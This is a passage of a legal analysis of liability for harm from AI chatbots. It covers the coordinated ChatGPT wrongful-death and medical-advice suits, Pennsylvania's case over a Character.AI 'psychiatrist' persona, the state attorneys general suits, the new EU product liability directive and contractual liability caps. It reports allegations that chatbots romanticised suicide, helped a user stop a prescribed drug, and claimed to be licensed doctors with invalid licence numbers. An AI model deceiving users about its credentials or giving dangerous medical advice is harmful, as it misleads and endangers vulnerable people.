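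OpenAI's strongest defense may be on causation. The family has to show that Adam would probably have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently. OpenAI can cite the traditional rule on suicide and the times it says ChatGPT told him to seek help.

#### The case since then

Raine is now part of a much larger proceeding. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court ordered twelve cases against OpenAI to be coordinated before one judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a court order on the petition for coordination, lists Raine alongside suits such as First County Bank, which concerns a woman killed by her son. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership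 team for the plaintiffs' lawyers on 4 August. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits.

These are steps in managing the litigation. Schulman does not appear to have ruled on the misuse defence or the terms of use, or to have set a trial date in Raine.

Two of the other suits show how differently the defence could apply. Zane Shamblin was 23, so OpenAI cannot rely on his age. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that his parents blame ChatGPT's upgrade to the GPT-4o model for his mental illness and suicide, so the alleged defect includes the company's decision to change the product. Mathias Habib of Lebanon was 15 and began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His father alleges that it acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and did not end the conversation or alert anyone when Mathias said he was thinking of suicide.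 If the allegations are true, no single message marks where he left the declared use, because much of the conversation would have looked like help with philosophy.

#### Has any court ruled on foreseeability?

No American court appears to have decided in 2026 whether confiding in a chatbot is a foreseeable use, or how much weight a usage policy carries against somebody it excludes. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and his estate alleges in federal court that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause that case while the California courts dealt with a state case over the mother's death, but he did not decide either question. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one.

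OpenAI raises foreseeability more directly in a federal suit in Florida over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is stronger than the one in Raine because the victims never used ChatGPT and American law rarely makes one person responsible for another's crime.

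A 2025 California law bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously, although the company can still dispute foreseeability and fault. Another California law covers companion chatbots, which it defines partly by whether a system is capable of meeting a user's social needs. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A general assistant may meet that definition however its maker describes it, which makes this a rare American law under which a product's capabilities can outweigh its declared use.

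### Medical advice to adults

Most of the coordinated cases concern mental health, but newer suits concern medical advice, the kind that AI companies most often exclude from intended use. Bowen Wan had epilepsy and was taking 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to prevent seizures. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT helped her reduce the dose to zero before she died. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegation that the reduction contributed to her death. The parents also contend that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed the schedule for reducing her dose (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Separately, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual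 guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lung (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

Foreseeability should be easy to prove in these cases, since OpenAI itself publishes how many people ask ChatGPT about health. It is harder to decide whether the advice made the product defective and how much blame belongs to an adult who stopped a prescribed drug without asking her doctor. A jury could well find both sides at fault. A company would be in a much better position if its model had told her plainly that stopping this drug can cause dangerous seizures than if the company had relied on its terms of use. Any such warning would be in the chat log.

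### When a state sues

A private claimant has to prove that the product injured somebody. State governments have brought cases that avoid this problem.

#### Pennsylvania and the false doctor

Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies on 1 May 2026 for practising medicine without a licence. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment, and agreed that judging whether medication could help was within its remit as a doctor. When he asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave an invalid licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted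 with Emilie about 45,500 times.

The state asks the court to order the company to stop. Under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, the state doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt.

Character Technologies relies on disclaimers in its app, which tell users that characters are not real people and that they should treat what characters say as fiction and not rely on it for professional advice. This is a more serious defence than a clause in the terms of service, because the notice appears in the chat. But a person who is unwell may believe the character's specific claim to hold licence PS306189 over a general notice that everything is fiction. The company can reply that everybody on a role-playing site knows the doctors are pretend, as viewers of a television drama do. That reply is less convincing because Emilie stayed in role when answering the licensing question.

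The suit also tests the view that whoever changes the use should be responsible for it. Users have created more than 18 million characters on Character.AI, but Pennsylvania sued the company that runs the platform, partly because a court order against the creator of one character would leave all the others online. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) reports the same behaviour on five other sites, including Replika and Talkie, each of which produced a false Pennsylvania licence number. On some of these sites, the reporter first had to write the description of a doctor, which gives those companies a better argument that the user created the problem.

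The Commonwealth Court does not appear to have ruled on the petition by early December.

#### Eight attorneys general against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. The main accusation is deception, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI promoted its products as safe, particularly to parents, while ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June.

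The attorneys general base their case mainly on OpenAI's general promises rather than on the uses it declared for ChatGPT. They allege that the 12+ and 13+ age ratings the company claimed for its app contributed to a false appearance of safety. A declared limit on who may use a product can therefore count against the company that set it, if the company knew the product was unsafe for the people allowed to use it or did little to keep others out.

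### The new European directive

The EU is replacing its 1985 product liability rules. Directive 2024/2853 covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the old rules continue to apply to earlier ones. The directive's recitals treat a product as newly supplied when it is substantially modified, including by a software update, so the cutoff is less clear for an assistant that changes every few months. If OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT in 2027, the new rules will probably apply to ChatGPT from then on.

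Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. Germany's government, for example, approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's 1989 act. An injured person sues under national law and generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. If her country is late, she must therefore rely on its existing law, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as they can.

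#### Software is a product, but information is not

The directive expressly covers software, whether sold on a disk or supplied through the cloud, and its recitals mention AI systems. A chatbot company in Europe will therefore find it hard to argue that it provides only a service. The directive does not cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

The recitals also state that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had taken the same position under the old rules in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice hurt her foot. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

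A chatbot that gave the same advice would be a difficult case. The company would argue that the sentence about horseradish is information wherever it appears. The injured user would argue that the newspaper printed what a columnist wrote, whereas the chatbot's software produced the mistake. The user's argument seems stronger. If every answer counted as information, the directive would cover a chatbot that wiped a user's files but not one that invented a dose, which would be a strange result for a law that deliberately includes AI. However, no court has decided this question, and most claims over chatbots depend on it.

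#### What makes a product defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider how the company presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, and the particular needs of the group it is meant for. According to the recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the foreseeable behaviour of children, and a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe.

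This gives much less weight to a maker's declaration than European device law does. An adults-only rule remains relevant because it affects what people may expect, but a judge can still ask what the company should have expected of teenagers.

The injured person must still prove damage, a defect and a causal link. Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to mental health, so a year of growing loneliness would count only if it led to a diagnosable illness. National courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A company whose declared uses keep its assistant out of the AI Act's high-risk class has fewer such rules to break.

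#### Whoever substantially modifies a product

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. If product safety law doesn't define a substantial modification, the directive defines it as a change in the product's performance, purpose or type that the original maker did not foresee in its risk assessment and that creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

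The test resembles Article 25 of the AI Act, under which a firm that gives a system a new high-risk purpose takes over the provider's duties. However, the directive requires a modification of the product. An employer who uses an unchanged assistant to rank applicants may therefore trigger Article 25 without becoming a manufacturer under the directive. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for triage probably modifies it, while one that only writes long instructions for it falls between that case and the employer's.

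Under the directive, a maker remains responsible for a change it foresaw. In theory this rewards makers for foreseeing less, but a thin risk assessment would reflect badly on the maker in any lawsuit about the original design.

Several companies may be liable for the same harm, and the injured person can then recover the full amount from any of them. A court may reduce the award if the injured person was also at fault.

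### How contracts move the cost

The rules above determine whom an injured person can sue, but the companies often settle by contract which of them ends up paying. These contracts usually cap the AI company's liability, commonly at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. They also usually include an indemnity, in which the customer promises to cover claims arising from its own product.

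Suppose the toy firm in case B paid the AI company €100,000 last year under a contract of this kind, and a European court awards a child €2 million.

| Whom the child's family sues | What happens next | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The toy firm | It recovers at most €100,000 from the AI company, and perhaps nothing | Mostly or entirely the toy firm |
| The AI company | It pays, then claims the money from the toy firm under the indemnity | The toy firm, if it can pay |
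| The AI company, after the toy firm has gone bankrupt | The indemnity is worthless | The AI company |

The child's family signed neither the cap nor the indemnity, so neither limits the child's claim. The directive also bars a company from excluding or limiting its liability to an injured person by contract. That rule also applies to OpenAI's consumer terms, which have capped its liability at the greater of $100 and a year's fees. Such a cap may still deter claims from people who don't know it is unenforceable, and it can limit a claim by an American business customer that has lost only money.

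A vendor of clinical software may ask a hospital to agree that clinicians will verify every output and that the hospital will cover any claims. The hospital may then have to pay for a fault in the model that none of its staff could have detected. A large hospital chain can negotiate better terms, but a small clinic usually has to accept the vendor's.

### Liability in the three cases

In the table, "settled" means the rule is well established, even if the parties could still argue about the facts. "Open" means courts have not yet decided how the rule applies to a chatbot. The European column assumes that the new directive covers the product and that the country has adopted it.

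| Case and actor | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| **A: the paediatrician** | Settled: liable for malpractice if she fell below the standard of care | Settled: liable under national rules on medical negligence |
| **A: the hospital** | Settled for its employees' malpractice; open for its own choice of a general assistant as a dosing tool | Settled in most countries for its staff; open whether adapting the assistant makes it a manufacturer |
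| **A: the AI company** | Open: the use was foreseeable, but a trained doctor could have checked the dose | Open: depends on whether a wrong dose is a software defect or information |
| **B: the toy firm** | Settled that it answers for a defective toy; open whether the toy's words can be the defect | Settled that it is the manufacturer; open whether the toy's words can be the defect |
| **B: the AI company** | Open: a component supplier is liable if the component is defective or it took a substantial part in building it into the toy | Open: liable for a defective component, but a model fit for adults may not be defective |
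| **C: the AI company** | Open: the coordinated California cases raise the issue, and the company disputes that it sells a product | Open: foreseeable use by children counts against it, but the information question remains |
| **C: the boy** | Settled that a jury may reduce damages for his own fault, judged by his age; open by how much | Settled that a court may reduce damages for his fault; open by how much |
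| **C: his parents** | Open: poor supervision might reduce damages they claim for themselves | Open: depends on national law |
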